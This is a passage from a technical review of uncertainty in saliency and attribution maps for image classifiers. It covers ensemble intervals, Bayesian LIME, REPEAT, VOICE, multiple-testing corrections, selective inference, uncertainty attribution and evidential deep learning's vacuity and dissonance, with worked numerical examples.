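The same trade-off appears in medical images. Bykov and colleagues trained a network with dropout to recognise lung cancer in tissue samples and compared its maps with cancer cells that pathologists had marked. The ranking score was 0.61 for the 5th-percentile map, 0.66 for the average map and 0.72 for the 99th-percentile map. The researchers suggest using low percentiles to find the most reliable evidence and high ones for screening, where missing a small tumour is a serious error. A strict three-state mask would leave many real cancer cells neutral.

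Percentiles also work when the scores don't follow a normal distribution. For a picture of trousers, Bykov and colleagues sorted the maps from one dropout network into seven clusters with visibly different patterns. Suppose there are two clusters, and a region scores 5 bits in half of the maps and 1 bit in the other half. The average is 3 and the standard deviation is 2, so the interval within two standard deviations of the average runs from −1 to 7. This includes zero, so the region is marked neutral, even though its score is positive in every map and its percentiles run from 1 to 5.

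### The coefficient of variation

Another common summary is the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the average. *Uncertainty Quantification for Gradient-based Explanations in Neural Networks* (Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro, 2024) uses it to combine an explanation and its uncertainty in one map. The paper tests ensembles, dropout and two related methods on small photographs and pictures of faces.

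A coefficient below 0.5 in absolute value means that the average is more than two standard deviations from zero, which is the two-deviation rule with $t=0$. It has the same weakness, since the coefficient is 0.25 both for the region with an average of 2.0 bits and for the trivial one with an average of 0.02 bits.

Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro found low uncertainty for Guided Backpropagation. Selvaraju and colleagues got nearly identical maps for "cat" and "dog" from the same method. A map that barely depends on the class can be very stable across networks, so low uncertainty doesn't show that the map explains the chosen class.

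Roddan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Image Classification with Reduced Overconfidence for Tissue Characterisation*, propose the coefficient as a "risk map" for surgeons. Their system runs a brain-tumour classifier ten times with dropout and shows the average map next to the coefficient. They advise against trusting a highlighted area unless its coefficient is low. They also describe the variation as uncalibrated and mention doubts about whether dropout approximates Bayesian inference. A surgeon therefore can't read the coefficient as a probability of error.

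### How many maps are enough

Roddan and colleagues settled on ten maps as a compromise between explanation quality and speed. An interval needs more. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, use a result that holds for any distribution of scores. If the order of the maps carries no information, the range from the lowest to the highest of $K$ scores contains the next score with a probability of at least

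$$\frac{K-1}{K+1}.$$

For a five-member ensemble this is 67 per cent, and for ten dropout runs it is 82 per cent. Reaching 95 per cent takes 39 maps. Chen and colleagues checked the result by leaving out one ensemble member at a time. The range of the other four contained the omitted member's score 60.1 per cent of the time, against a predicted 60 per cent.

Assuming a normal distribution helps, but five maps give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. An interval that extends two estimated deviations either side of the average of their scores contains the next score about 86 per cent of the time. To contain it 95 per cent of the time, the interval would have to extend about three deviations either side.

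Even an interval with perfect coverage would only predict the next map from the same source. If all the maps come from dropout runs of one trained network, the interval can be accurate for the next dropout run but wrong for a retrained network.

Chen and colleagues worked with voltage recordings from power networks instead of images. They generated the disturbances themselves, so they knew where each one began and ended. Besides averages, quantiles and the coefficient of variation, they define an agreement set, the positions where at least a fraction $\eta$ of the maps exceed a threshold $\delta$. With $\delta$ as the minimum effect size and $\eta = 0.95$, this set is the certain-positive part of a mask. Counting scores below $-\delta$ in the same way gives the certain-negative part. Chen and colleagues left evaluating agreement sets to future work. In their tests they also turned negative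 scores into positive ones, so their results provide no evidence about negative labels.

Their results do show where networks tend to disagree. For the seven kinds of disturbance that were hardest to locate, the 5 per cent quantile put 19 per cent of its total score inside the true disturbance, compared with 15 per cent for the average map. But the quantile overlapped less with the disturbance as a whole, because the networks agreed about the disturbance's core and disagreed near its start and end. In an image, the same pattern would mark the middle of an object as certain positive and its edges as neutral.

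A region's attribution can also be certain across networks but depend on small details of the input. When Chen and colleagues added moderate noise to the recordings, the correlation between the old and new average maps fell to 0.14. Comparing five networks on the same clean input can't detect this sensitivity.

### Noise in the explanation method

LIME and KernelSHAP can produce different maps for the same image and network because both choose at random which image segments to hide. LIME hides combinations of segments, runs the classifier on each altered image and fits a linear model to the outputs, giving more weight to images that resemble the original. Each segment's coefficient is its score. KernelSHAP fits the same type of model with different weights, so that the coefficients estimate Shapley values.

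Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, added intervals to both methods. They write the classifier's output $y$ for an altered image as

$$y = \phi^\top z + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}\!\left(0, \frac{\sigma^2}{\pi(z)}\right),$$

where $z$ lists the visible segments as 1 and the hidden ones as 0, $\phi$ contains the segments' scores, and $\pi(z)$ is the weight of the altered image. The error $\varepsilon$ is the part of the output that the linear model fails to reproduce. Bayes' rule then gives a probability distribution for the scores. Its centre is the usual LIME or KernelSHAP result, and its width gives a 95 per cent credible interval for each segment, which can go straight into the labelling rule. The scores are changes in probability; fitting the model to log-odds instead would put them in bits.

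In an example from criminal justice data, plain LIME gave contradictory results with 100 and with 2,000 altered inputs. The intervals explain why, since with 100 inputs they overlapped so much that no feature was clearly the most important, while with 2,000 one feature stood out.

Slack and colleagues also derive how many altered images a given precision requires. If $W$ is the distance from the score to either end of a 95 per cent interval, the total is roughly

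$$N = \frac{4s^2}{\bar\pi\,(W/1.96)^2},$$

where a short trial run supplies $s^2$, the linear model's average squared error, and $\bar\pi$, the average weight. With $s^2 = 0.02$ and $\bar\pi = 0.5$, an interval of ±0.05 takes about 250 images and an interval of ±0.025 about 1,000. Choosing the altered images whose outputs the linear model predicts least confidently made the process up to twice as fast.

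Using more altered images narrows the intervals but can't correct a poor fit by the linear model. The two-dog detector outputs 0.95 when both dogs are visible, 0.94 when one is, and 0.50 when neither is. If all four combinations count equally, the best linear model gives each dog a score of 0.225, and with enough samples the interval around that score becomes arbitrarily narrow. But hiding one dog changes the output by only 0.01 if the other is visible, and by 0.44 if it isn't. Slack and colleagues prove that as the number of altered images grows, the uncertainty of the scores goes to zero, while the error term converges to the misfit of the linear model. They recommend the error term as a measure of the explanation's quality, and it should be reported with any mask based on LIME.

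A region's score can vary both because the networks differ and because the explanation method is noisy. Chen and colleagues split this variance into the variance between the networks' average scores and the average variance within each network. Estimating the two parts requires running the explanation method several times on every network.

Splitting the variance shows whether more computation can make a neutral region certain. Suppose that, for the region with an average of 1.2 bits and a standard deviation of 1.0, a quarter of the variance comes from differences between networks and the rest from LIME's sampling. Using sixteen times as many altered images would reduce the standard deviation to about 0.54 and narrow the interval to between 0.1 and 2.3, so with $t=0$ the region would become certain-positive. With $t=0.5$ it would stay neutral however many altered images were used, because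 the differences between networks alone have a standard deviation of 0.5, which keeps the interval at least as wide as 0.2 to 2.2.

### Uncertain scores and certain labels

A region's score can vary a lot without putting its label in doubt. *REPEAT* (Wickstrøm, Brüsch and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two pixels that both have an importance of 5.6, one with an uncertainty of ±0.1 and the other of ±1.2. If every pixel above 2 counts as important, both pixels are certainly important, but a map of standard deviations would still mark the second as uncertain.

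REPEAT measures the certainty of the label directly. It explains a network's internal representation of an image, the list of numbers that later layers work with, instead of a class score. The procedure has four steps:

1. Hide random parts of the image many times and record how similar the representation remains. A pixel is important if the representation stays similar when the pixel is visible. This step is an earlier method called RELAX.
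2. Call each pixel important or unimportant, depending on whether its score reaches the average of the map.
3. Repeat both steps with new random masks, ten times in total.
4. Estimate the probability $p$ that the pixel is important, and use $p(1-p)$ as its uncertainty.

If $p$ is the share of runs in which a pixel is important, the uncertainty is 0 for ten runs out of ten, 0.09 for nine, and 0.25 (the maximum) for five.

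The published formula, however, multiplies each "important" label by the pixel's score divided by the highest score in that map, so that the important pixels can also be ranked. A pixel that passes the threshold in all ten runs with half the maximum score therefore gets $p=0.5$ and the highest possible uncertainty. The simple share of runs suits a mask better, because the published formula again confuses the size of a score with its certainty, which the method is meant to prevent.

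Wickstrøm and colleagues tested whether the uncertainty maps depend on what a network has learned. If they do, maps from a trained network should be more concentrated than maps from one with random weights. On everyday photographs, REPEAT was the only method to pass, scoring 0.48 on one type of network and 0.13 on another, where a score below zero is a failure. RELAX's own uncertainty scored −0.08 and −0.07. Wickstrøm and colleagues also used total uncertainty to distinguish satellite images from everyday photographs, assuming that uncertainty should be higher for unfamiliar images. REPEAT separated the two almost perfectly, while RELAX ranked them the wrong way round, with lower uncertainty for the satellite images.

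These tests compare whole maps and don't check individual labels. A three-state mask would also need a second threshold, for negative scores. Both thresholds should be fixed amounts of evidence, because a threshold set at each map's average always marks some pixels as important, even in an image where none of them matters. Since all ten runs use the same network, the result doesn't show whether a retrained network would produce similar maps.

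### Variation between contrast classes

*VOICE* (Prabhushankar and AlRegib, 2024) measures uncertainty by varying the class that the prediction is contrasted with. For a predicted class $P$, it makes one map for every other class $Q$ with a probability above 0.00001, to show why the network predicted $P$ rather than $Q$. It makes each map with a gradient method such as Grad-CAM, but replaces the logit with a loss that compares $P$ and $Q$. The uncertainty map shows each pixel's variance across these maps, rescaled for display.

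In a photograph of a bull mastiff, Grad-CAM highlights the dog's face, while VOICE highlights areas around it, especially the snout. Prabhushankar and AlRegib argue that this happens because other breeds have similar snouts, so the snout's role depends on which breed the network compares with the mastiff.

Prabhushankar and AlRegib then tested 500 ImageNet photographs on six networks. The explanation and its uncertainty usually overlapped more when the prediction was wrong. For Grad-CAM on the VGG-16 network, the overlap (the shared area divided by the combined area) was 0.39 for correct predictions and 0.52 for wrong ones. The exception was a newer network, the Swin Transformer, where two of the four explanation methods showed the reverse. They attribute this to the coarse 7 by 7 maps, which create false overlaps when stretched to the size of the image. A stricter cut-off restored the expected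 pattern for one of the two methods.

A high variance in VOICE marks a region whose role depends on the alternative class. The variance does not give an interval for the region's score, because each map compares the class with a different alternative, and the maps can differ even if each is exact and perfectly repeatable. For example, a snout that separates a mastiff from a cat but not from a boxer has a high variance. A high variance also doesn't show that the region makes the classifier uncertain about the class. The variance is useful for deciding which classes to compare, but not for deciding whether a region is certain-positive or neutral.

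### Testing many regions at once

A mask requires a separate test for each region, so more regions mean more false labels on average. A 14 by 14 Grad-CAM map has 196 cells. Suppose that none of them has any effect and that each test has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly marking a cell positive or negative. On average, 9.8 cells will be marked wrongly, about half of them positive and half negative. If the tests are independent, only about one image in 23,000 will have a completely neutral mask.

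This calculation applies to tests of the average that use intervals of two standard errors. The interval of two standard deviations across networks is stricter. If scores are normally distributed with a true average of zero, it would mislabel about two of the 196 cells when computed from five maps, and almost none when computed from ten. However, it also leaves regions with real but variable effects neutral.

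The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the error level by the number of tests. Each cell must then pass at the 0.026 per cent level, so its interval extends about 3.7 standard errors on each side instead of two. This keeps the chance of any false label in the mask to at most 5 per cent. *Three-dimensional Cardiovascular Imaging-Genetics* (2017), a study of heart shape, describes an alternative with the same aim. This method shuffles the data many times, records the highest score in each resulting map and uses the 95th percentile of these maxima as the cut-off. The study describes this as too cautious for finding extended areas, where a few false points do little harm.

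It therefore uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false labels among all signed labels. The procedure sorts the p-values of the $M$ regions from smallest to largest and finds the largest $i$ for which

$$p_{(i)} \le \frac{i}{M}\,\alpha.$$

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure finds the largest $i$ for which the $i$-th smallest of $m$ p-values is at most $i\alpha/m$, then labels the regions with the $i$ smallest p-values. Suppose the four smallest of 196 p-values are 0.0001, 0.0004, 0.0007 and 0.004, and $\alpha$ is 0.05. Their limits are 0.00026, 0.00051, 0.00077 and 0.00102, so only the first three regions get labels if no later p-value is within its own limit. Bonferroni would label only the first. In a mask with 40 signed regions, the expected number of false labels is about two at most. The procedure does not limit how many neutral regions have real effects.

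The guarantee holds if the tests are independent or have a certain kind of positive dependence. Neighbouring patches often meet this condition because their scores rise and fall together. But in methods that divide a fixed class score among the regions, such as CAM, a higher score for one region leaves less for the others. Burns and colleagues point to a stricter version, the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, whose guarantee holds under any dependence.

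Strong results in neighbouring regions can also make a region's own result more credible. Tansey, Koyejo and colleagues (*False discovery rate smoothing*, 2014) search for connected areas with strong results, then relax the cut-off inside them and tighten it elsewhere, while keeping the overall rate of false discoveries fixed. On brain scans, this gave more plausible patterns than the standard procedures. In a mask, it would help with large objects but could mark a small, isolated piece of evidence as neutral.

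### Getting a p-value for each region

Burns and colleagues get p-values by replacing a region with plausible random content. If $K$ replacements give $K$ class scores, the p-value for a positive effect is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of replacements that score at least as high as the original}}{K+1}.$$

The p-value for a negative effect is calculated by counting the replacements that score no higher than the original image. With ten replacements, as Zintgraf and colleagues used for each window, the smallest possible p-value is 1/11, or 0.09, so no region could pass at 5 per cent, however strong its effect. If only one of 196 regions has an effect, it needs 3,919 replacements to pass the corrected limit, and testing every region this way takes about 770,000 runs of the classifier.

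Their faster version, the One-Shot Feature Test, uses one replacement per region. It computes the difference $z_r$ between the original score and the score with the replacement. For a region without an effect, a positive difference is as likely as a negative one, so the number of strongly negative differences indicates how many of the strongly positive ones are due to chance. The test labels all regions with $z_r \ge z^*$, where $z^*$ is a cut-off that satisfies

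$$\frac{1+\#\{z_r\le -z^*\}}{\#\{z_r\ge z^*\}}\le\alpha.$$

In a photograph of two impalas, this test selected only the animal on the right, while LIME selected only the one on the left. Replacing the right-hand animal sharply lowered the probability of "impala", but replacing the left-hand one hardly changed it.

The shortcut suits a three-state mask poorly because it treats all negative differences as noise. Regions that count against the class would raise the cut-off and hide positive ones. A two-sided version exists, but it squares the differences and so loses their sign. The formula also requires at least 20 selected regions at a level of 5 per cent, so the test can't label a single decisive patch.

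### Regions chosen from the data

Testing only the brightest region to avoid these corrections makes the problem worse. If 196 regions have no effect and their scores are pure noise with a standard error of 1, the highest score will be about 2.7 on average. A test that treats that region as if it had been picked in advance gives a p-value of about 0.007. Choosing a region for its high score makes the score an overestimate, which Burns and colleagues call the "winner's curse".

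Miwa, Duy and Takeuchi (2023), in *Valid P-Value for Deep Learning-Driven Salient Region*, correct for the choice with a method called selective inference. They select the region where a CAM map exceeds a threshold and compare its average brightness with the same area in a reference image, such as the brain scan of a healthy person. An ordinary test would ask how often noise alone produces such a large difference. The selective test considers only those noisy versions of the image in which the network would have highlighted exactly the same region:

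$$p_{\text{selective}} = P\big(|T| \ge |T_{\text{observed}}| \;\big|\; \text{same region selected}\big).$$

Here $T$ is the difference in brightness. The full calculation also holds fixed the parts of the two images that don't affect $T$, which leaves a single line of possible images. Many common networks are piecewise linear, so an algorithm can move along this line and find every stretch where the selected region stays the same. The p-value then follows from a normal distribution restricted to those stretches.

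For a brain scan without a tumour, the ordinary p-value rounded to 0.00 and the selective one was 0.43. For a scan with a tumour, both rounded to 0.00. In simulations, a Bonferroni correction for every region the network could have selected also kept false positives down, but it detected far fewer real differences than the selective test.

A later paper, *Bounded P-values in Parametric Programming-based Selective Inference* (2023), instead compares the highlighted region with the rest of the same image. *Statistical Test for Attention Map in Vision Transformer* (2024) applies selective inference to the attention maps of vision transformers, a newer type of network.

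Miwa and colleagues and *Bounded P-values in Parametric Programming-based Selective Inference* test whether the highlighted area is brighter or darker than the comparison area, not whether the classifier uses that difference. The area could differ in brightness and have no influence on the class score, so a small selective p-value does not justify a certain-positive label. An area with the same average brightness could also influence the score through its texture.

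When the uncertainty in attribution scores comes from repeated maps, a simpler correction is to use half of the maps to choose the regions and the other half to compute their intervals. The winner's curse doesn't affect these intervals, because the second half of the maps played no part in the choice. If several regions are chosen, their intervals still need a correction for multiple testing. A distribution-free 95 per cent range requires at least 39 maps, so this method needs at least 78 in total.

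## Locating the regions that make the classifier uncertain

A region's score for "dog" can have a narrow interval even when the classifier gives "dog" and "wolf" equal probabilities. Uncertainty attribution looks for the source of that indecision. The quantity it divides among the regions is the classifier's predictive uncertainty, usually the entropy $H$ of its class probabilities, instead of a class score. Measured by removal, a region's uncertainty attribution is

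$$A_r = H(x) - H(x_{\setminus r}).$$

A positive value means that the region adds uncertainty, and a negative value means that it reduces it.

### Positive regions that add uncertainty

Consider a classifier with only two classes, "dog" and "wolf", and three photographs of an animal with a collar. In each one, the collar counts for "dog":

| "Dog" without the collar | "Dog" with the collar | Weight of evidence for "dog" | Uncertainty attribution |
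|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | +2 bits | +0.28 bits |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | +2 bits | −0.28 bits |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | +4 bits | 0 |

If the intervals are narrow, the collar is certain-positive in all three photographs. In the top row, it adds uncertainty because it conflicts with the rest of the picture, which looks like a wolf. In the bottom row, it reverses the classifier's answer but leaves the entropy unchanged, so a region that scores zero on an uncertainty map is not necessarily neutral.

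*Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (Wang, Duell and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar medical case, in which a model wrongly predicted lung cancer for a 71-year-old man who smoked and drank but was otherwise healthy. The paper's method assigned 0.48 of the total uncertainty of 0.916 to the yes-or-no feature "Smoker", which presumably also counted for cancer. An oncologist commented that the model needed to know how much the man smoked. The method tries to reconstruct the patient's data from the network's internal representation, then multiplies each feature's reconstruction error by that feature's share of the importance for the prediction. A feature that doesn't influence the prediction scores zero, so the main sources of uncertainty are always features that count for or against the class.

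### Dividing the entropy among pixels

Many attribution methods can explain entropy with little change. *Attribution of Predictive Uncertainties in Classification Models* (Perez, Skalski and colleagues, 2021) applied Integrated Gradients to a classifier of dogs and cats, and the map for one photograph marked a leash and a human hand as sources of uncertainty. But Integrated Gradients usually compares the image with a black one, so pixels that are already black always score zero. The method also uses half-faded versions of the image, which resemble nothing in the training data and add noise to the map.

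Perez and colleagues therefore start from a confident look-alike of the image. Besides the image and the classifier, they need a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks that compresses images into short lists of numbers and decodes such lists back into images. The method has four steps:

1. Search for a list that decodes to an image $x^0$ close to the original, which the classifier assigns to the same class with almost no uncertainty.
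2. Find the list that best reproduces the original image.
3. Move in a straight line from one list to the other and decode the points along it, so that every intermediate image is plausible. A short direct step then corrects the remaining difference from the original.
4. For each pixel, add up how much its changes along this path raised or lowered the entropy.

The pixel scores sum to $H(x) - H(x^0)$, which is almost all of the image's entropy. For a badly written digit, the path begins at a clear version of the same digit, and the highest scores go to the strokes that make the written digit unclear.

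To test the maps, Perez and colleagues blurred the highest-scoring pixels first and recorded the largest drop in entropy. For a smile classifier, their method produced a 32 per cent drop at the 5 per cent mark of the blurring. A straight path between the image and the same kind of look-alike gave 18 per cent, and plain Integrated Gradients gave 8 per cent. On handwritten digits, both methods with a look-alike removed about 75 per cent of the entropy at the 1 per cent mark, compared with 47 per cent for plain Integrated Gradients. The look-alike seems to provide most of the benefit for simple images, while the realistic path matters for faces. The method only works for types of images that a generative model can produce, such as faces, clothes or handwriting.

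Wang, Joshi and colleagues, in *Gradient-based Uncertainty Attribution for Explainable Bayesian Deep Learning* (2023), avoid the generative model. Their method, UA-Backprop, takes an image and an ensemble of networks, and sends the uncertainty backwards from the class probabilities to the logits and then to the pixels. If $\bar p_c$ is the average probability of class $c$ over $K$ networks, the class's share of the epistemic uncertainty is

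$$U_c = -\bar p_c \log \bar p_c + \frac{1}{K}\sum_k p_{c,k}\log p_{c,k}.$$

For example, if one network gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1, "dog" and "wolf" each account for 0.27 bits. UA-Backprop passes most of each class's share to that class's own logit, then spreads what each logit receives over the pixels in proportion to that logit's attribution map. The pixel scores add up exactly to the uncertainty.

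UA-Backprop does not allow negative scores, on the grounds that uncertainty comes from imperfections in the image. The collar that lowers the entropy by 0.28 bits therefore could not get a negative score, whereas the maps of Perez and colleagues have a separate colour for regions that lower the entropy. The version that Wang, Joshi and colleagues tested also uses the absolute values of the gradients, so a high score shows that a region affects the logit of a contested class but not whether it raises or lowers it. The class's own signed map is needed to show that.

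In blurring tests on four datasets of small images, UA-Backprop reduced epistemic uncertainty by 61 per cent on average, compared with 58 per cent for the best alternative, a version of Integrated Gradients that starts from a blurred image. That alternative did better on CIFAR-10, where it reduced uncertainty by 97 per cent, compared with 85 per cent for UA-Backprop, when up to 5 per cent of the pixels were blurred.

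Wang, Joshi and colleagues also retrained classifiers on small training sets, using the uncertainty maps to weight each part of the image. Average accuracy rose from 48.8 to 51.4 per cent. However, they multiplied each map value $M$ by $1-M$, which favours intermediate values over very high ones, so the gain doesn't show that the highest-scoring regions were the harmful ones.

### Searching for the regions to blur

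Because gradients can miss the effect of changing a whole region, Wang, Biswas and Ji, in *Optimization-based Uncertainty Attribution Via Learning Informative Perturbations* (2024), instead search for a small set of regions whose blurring makes the classifier more certain. With $M=1$ inside those regions and $M=0$ elsewhere, and with $\hat x$ as the blurred image, they minimise

$$U\big((1-M)\odot x + M\odot\hat x\big) + \lambda\,\lVert M\rVert.$$

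The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel. The first term is the uncertainty after blurring, and the second is a penalty that keeps the mask small.

The search takes an image, an ensemble of five networks and a set of segments from the Segment Anything Model, a general tool for outlining objects and their parts. It gives each segment a probability of belonging to the mask. It then draws a nearly binary mask from these probabilities, computes the uncertainty and adjusts the probabilities and the strength of the blur, usually repeating these steps 100 to 300 times. Each segment's final probability is its score.

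The blur needs to adapt because, as Wang, Biswas and Ji note, masking out a region tends to raise uncertainty even when that region is what made the classifier uncertain. This also affects the removal formula, because a grey square that raises the entropy by itself can give a confusing region a negative $A_r$ and make it look helpful.

Their main test used images with a known fault. They replaced a 10 by 10 patch in small test images with a patch from a training image and kept the 500 images whose uncertainty rose most. They then drew a box of the same size where the average score was highest and measured its overlap with the planted patch. On CIFAR-10 the overlap was 0.71 for the optimised masks and 0.27 for UA-Backprop. KernelSHAP reached 0.32 on pixels but 0.68 on the segments used by the optimised masks. Without the segments and the other refinements, the optimised masks fell to 0.33.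 Much of their advantage therefore came from the segments, perhaps because a pasted square has edges that are easy to outline.

On larger photographs, with patches of 100 by 100 pixels, the two methods performed similarly. The optimised masks had a slightly higher average overlap (0.63 against 0.62), but UA-Backprop found more of the patches, with an overlap above one half in 70 per cent of images, against 64 per cent for the optimised masks. UA-Backprop was also about ten times faster, taking 10 seconds per image instead of 103.

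A second test used images that were initially uncertain. On CIFAR-10, blurring the top 2 per cent of pixels reduced uncertainty by 86 per cent with the optimised masks and by 37 per cent with UA-Backprop. The comparison favours the optimised masks because they were produced by searching for pixels whose blurring reduces uncertainty.

### Vacuity and dissonance

Entropy can't be used to tell why a classifier is undecided. With two classes, it is 1 bit both for an image that contains nothing relevant and for one with equally strong evidence for both classes. Evidential deep learning separates these cases by training a single network to output a non-negative amount of evidence for each class. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential Deep Learning and Its Applications*, trace it to subjective logic, an extension of probability that assigns an explicit share of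 belief to "I don't know".

If $e_k$ is the evidence for class $k$ and there are $K$ classes, the total strength is the summed evidence plus the number of classes:

$$S = \sum_{k=1}^{K} e_k + K, \qquad b_k = \frac{e_k}{S}, \qquad u = \frac{K}{S}.$$

Here $b_k$ is the belief in class $k$, and $u$ is the vacuity. The beliefs and the vacuity add up to 1. Dividing the vacuity equally among the $K$ classes gives probabilities, $p_k = b_k + u/K$. The evidence works like a count of observations. The formula adds one imaginary observation per class, so the probabilities are equal when there is no evidence.

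Dissonance is high when beliefs in different classes are both large and similar in size. With two classes, it is twice the smaller belief. Three cases show how the measures differ:

| Evidence for "dog" and "wolf" | Total strength | Beliefs | Probabilities | Vacuity | Dissonance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 0 | 10 | 0.8 and 0 | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0 and 0 | 2 | 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
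| 9 and 9 | 20 | 0.45 and 0.45 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The probabilities are identical in the last two rows, but the vacuity is ten times higher in the row with no evidence. The last row has lower vacuity than the first, although its classes are tied. Low vacuity means there is plenty of evidence, whether or not it favors one class.

According to Gao and colleagues, researchers often treat vacuity as epistemic uncertainty, while dissonance can contain both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty and matches neither exactly.

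Vacuity also depends on the number of classes. If "dog" and "wolf" each have 9 units of evidence and the other 998 classes have none, the total strength is 1,018 and the vacuity is 0.98, compared with 0.1 if "dog" and "wolf" are the only classes. A vacuity cut-off chosen for one classifier therefore can't simply be used for another. *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) discusses versions that replace $K$ with an adjustable constant. With a constant of 2, as earlier work suggested, the vacuity in this example would be 0.1 for any number of classes.

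### The Uncertainty Activation Map

Vacuity and dissonance each give one number for the whole image. Jeong and colleagues spread them over the pixels in a pair of maps that they call the Uncertainty Activation Map. They start with an evidential network and make one attribution map per class with FullGrad, a gradient method that also counts the contributions of the network's bias terms. They rescale each class's map to run from 0 to 1. If $G_k(i,j)$ is the rescaled value for class $k$ at a pixel, the vacuity map is

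$$u(i,j) = 1 - \sum_k b_k\, G_k(i,j).$$

In one of the paper's examples, a CIFAR-10 photograph of a cat, the belief is 0.35 for "cat" and 0.37 for "dog", and the vacuity of the whole image is 0.28. A pixel with the maximum value on both maps has a vacuity of $1 - 0.35 - 0.37 = 0.28$. A pixel with half the maximum on both has a vacuity of 0.64, and one with zero on both has a vacuity of 1.

The vacuity map is therefore an inverted map of belief. Any pixel that no class uses gets the highest possible vacuity, even when the network classifies the image with complete confidence. A patch of grass that doesn't affect the classification looks the same as a patch where the network recognises nothing. The final display also rescales the vacuity to run from 0 to 1 again, so it doesn't show whether the overall level is high or low.

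The dissonance map compares every pair of classes with beliefs above 0.1. For each pair, Jeong and colleagues multiply the balance between the two classes' map values, the average of those values and the average belief. Leaving aside a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the product simplifies to

$$D_{kl}(i,j) = \min\big(G_k(i,j),\, G_l(i,j)\big)\cdot\frac{b_k+b_l}{2},$$

and the map shows the average over all pairs. If fewer than two classes pass the threshold, the map is zero everywhere. Suppose that a pixel on the cat's face has 0.9 on the "cat" map and 0.8 on the "dog" map. Its dissonance is $0.8 \times 0.36 = 0.29$. A pixel on the body with 0.1 and 0.7 gets only 0.04. In the actual photograph, the dissonance map highlighted the face and upper body.

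Another example is an image of the Statue of Liberty and a parachutist, given to a classifier that has no class for statues. The belief is 0.47 for "parachute" and 0.33 for "church", so the image has a high dissonance of 0.65. But the "parachute" map highlights the parachutist and the "church" map highlights the statue, with little overlap. The conflict is between two regions that support different classes. On a three-state mask, the parachutist could be certain-positive for "parachute" and the statue certain-positive for "church", with no conflict inside either region. Since the formula requires overlap, the pixel values must be low nearly everywhere, although rescaling them for display can make them look high.

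### How well the maps performed

Jeong and colleagues tested the maps on handwritten digits, photographs of house numbers, CIFAR-10, ten classes of larger ImageNet photographs, and brain scans in four stages of dementia. They compared FullGrad with Integrated Gradients and SHAP as the source of the class maps. For up to 200 correctly classified images per class, they removed pixels in order of their map values, once from the highest down and once from the lowest up. The difference between the two orders, averaged over the datasets, was:

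| Map | Expected sign | FullGrad | Integrated Gradients | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | positive | +0.44 | +0.33 | +0.33 |
| Vacuity | negative | −0.17 | −0.22 | −0.23 |
| Dissonance | positive | +0.14 | +0.09 | +0.11 |

All the signs are as expected, but the vacuity result adds little to the belief result. The vacuity map inverts belief, so removing the pixels with the lowest vacuity removes those with the most evidence, which naturally makes the network less certain. On CIFAR-10 the FullGrad scores for the two orders were also close, at 0.40 and 0.49, so removing the supposedly empty areas first was nearly as harmful as removing the informative ones first.

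The dissonance map has weaker support because few images contained conflicting evidence. Only five digit images and 33 brain scans did, and 21 of those scans came from a single class. On the brain scans, the SHAP version's result had the wrong sign, and the FullGrad version's result of +0.02 was very small compared with its variation.

In another test, the researchers rotated a handwritten 9 in steps from upright to upside down. Dissonance peaked near the angles where the network's answer changed. Vacuity was high at every angle, even for the upright digit, which the network classified correctly, so high vacuity didn't indicate that the rotated digits were less familiar.

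One of the published examples also conflicts with the formulas. For a brain scan, the beliefs in two stages of dementia are 0.49 and 0.36, which leaves at most 0.15 for vacuity, but the reported vacuity is 0.37.

Jeong and colleagues themselves identify a more basic limit. The network computes its beliefs from the whole image, and the maps only distribute them across it. The network might produce a belief of 0.9 in "dog" and a vacuity of 0.1 from a dog's face alone, but 0.3 and 0.7 from the partly hidden body alone. The maps can't recover these separate values. Jeong and colleagues suggest dividing the image into 50 to 100 segments and running the network on each one alone, which takes one run per segment.

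### Two neutral regions with different causes

A three-state mask needs that suggestion to explain why a region is neutral. Suppose an evidential network for "dog" and "wolf" is given two patches separately. A patch of grass gives evidence of 0 for each class, and a patch with a snout gives evidence of 9 for each. Both patches leave the probability of "dog" at 0.5, so the region-alone rule gives them a weight of zero and marks them neutral. But the grass has a vacuity of 1 and a dissonance of 0, while the snout has a vacuity of 0.1 and a dissonance of 0.9. The mask could show the grass in plain grey and the snout in striped grey.

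The difference helps the viewer decide what to look at next. The grass contains no useful evidence, so the answer must come from elsewhere in the picture. The snout contains strong evidence that doesn't distinguish between the classes being compared, though it might still rule out "cat" if the classifier had that class.

A single patch on a grey background looks unlike any training image, so its vacuity may be high because of the background. Running the network on the background without the patch gives a baseline for comparison. Measuring vacuity also requires a network trained to produce evidence. The logits of an ordinary softmax network are not amounts of evidence, because they can be negative and only the differences between them matter.

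### Does vacuity measure ignorance?

The training itself has drawn the strongest criticism of evidential deep learning. Uncertainty from a lack of knowledge should shrink as the training set grows. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, proved that for a wide class of training objectives it doesn't. With the most common type, the ideal network outputs

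$$e_k = \frac{1}{\lambda}\, p(k\mid x),$$

where $p(k\mid x)$ is the true probability of class $k$ for the image, and $\lambda$ is a setting that controls how strongly training pulls the network towards having no evidence. The size of the training set doesn't appear in the formula.

The total evidence is then $1/\lambda$ for every familiar image. With two classes, the vacuity is $2/12$, or 0.17, when $\lambda = 0.1$ and 0.02 when $\lambda = 0.01$, however many photographs the network learned from. The 9 units of evidence for each class in the example above could therefore result from nothing more than two equally likely classes and a $\lambda$ of $1/18$.

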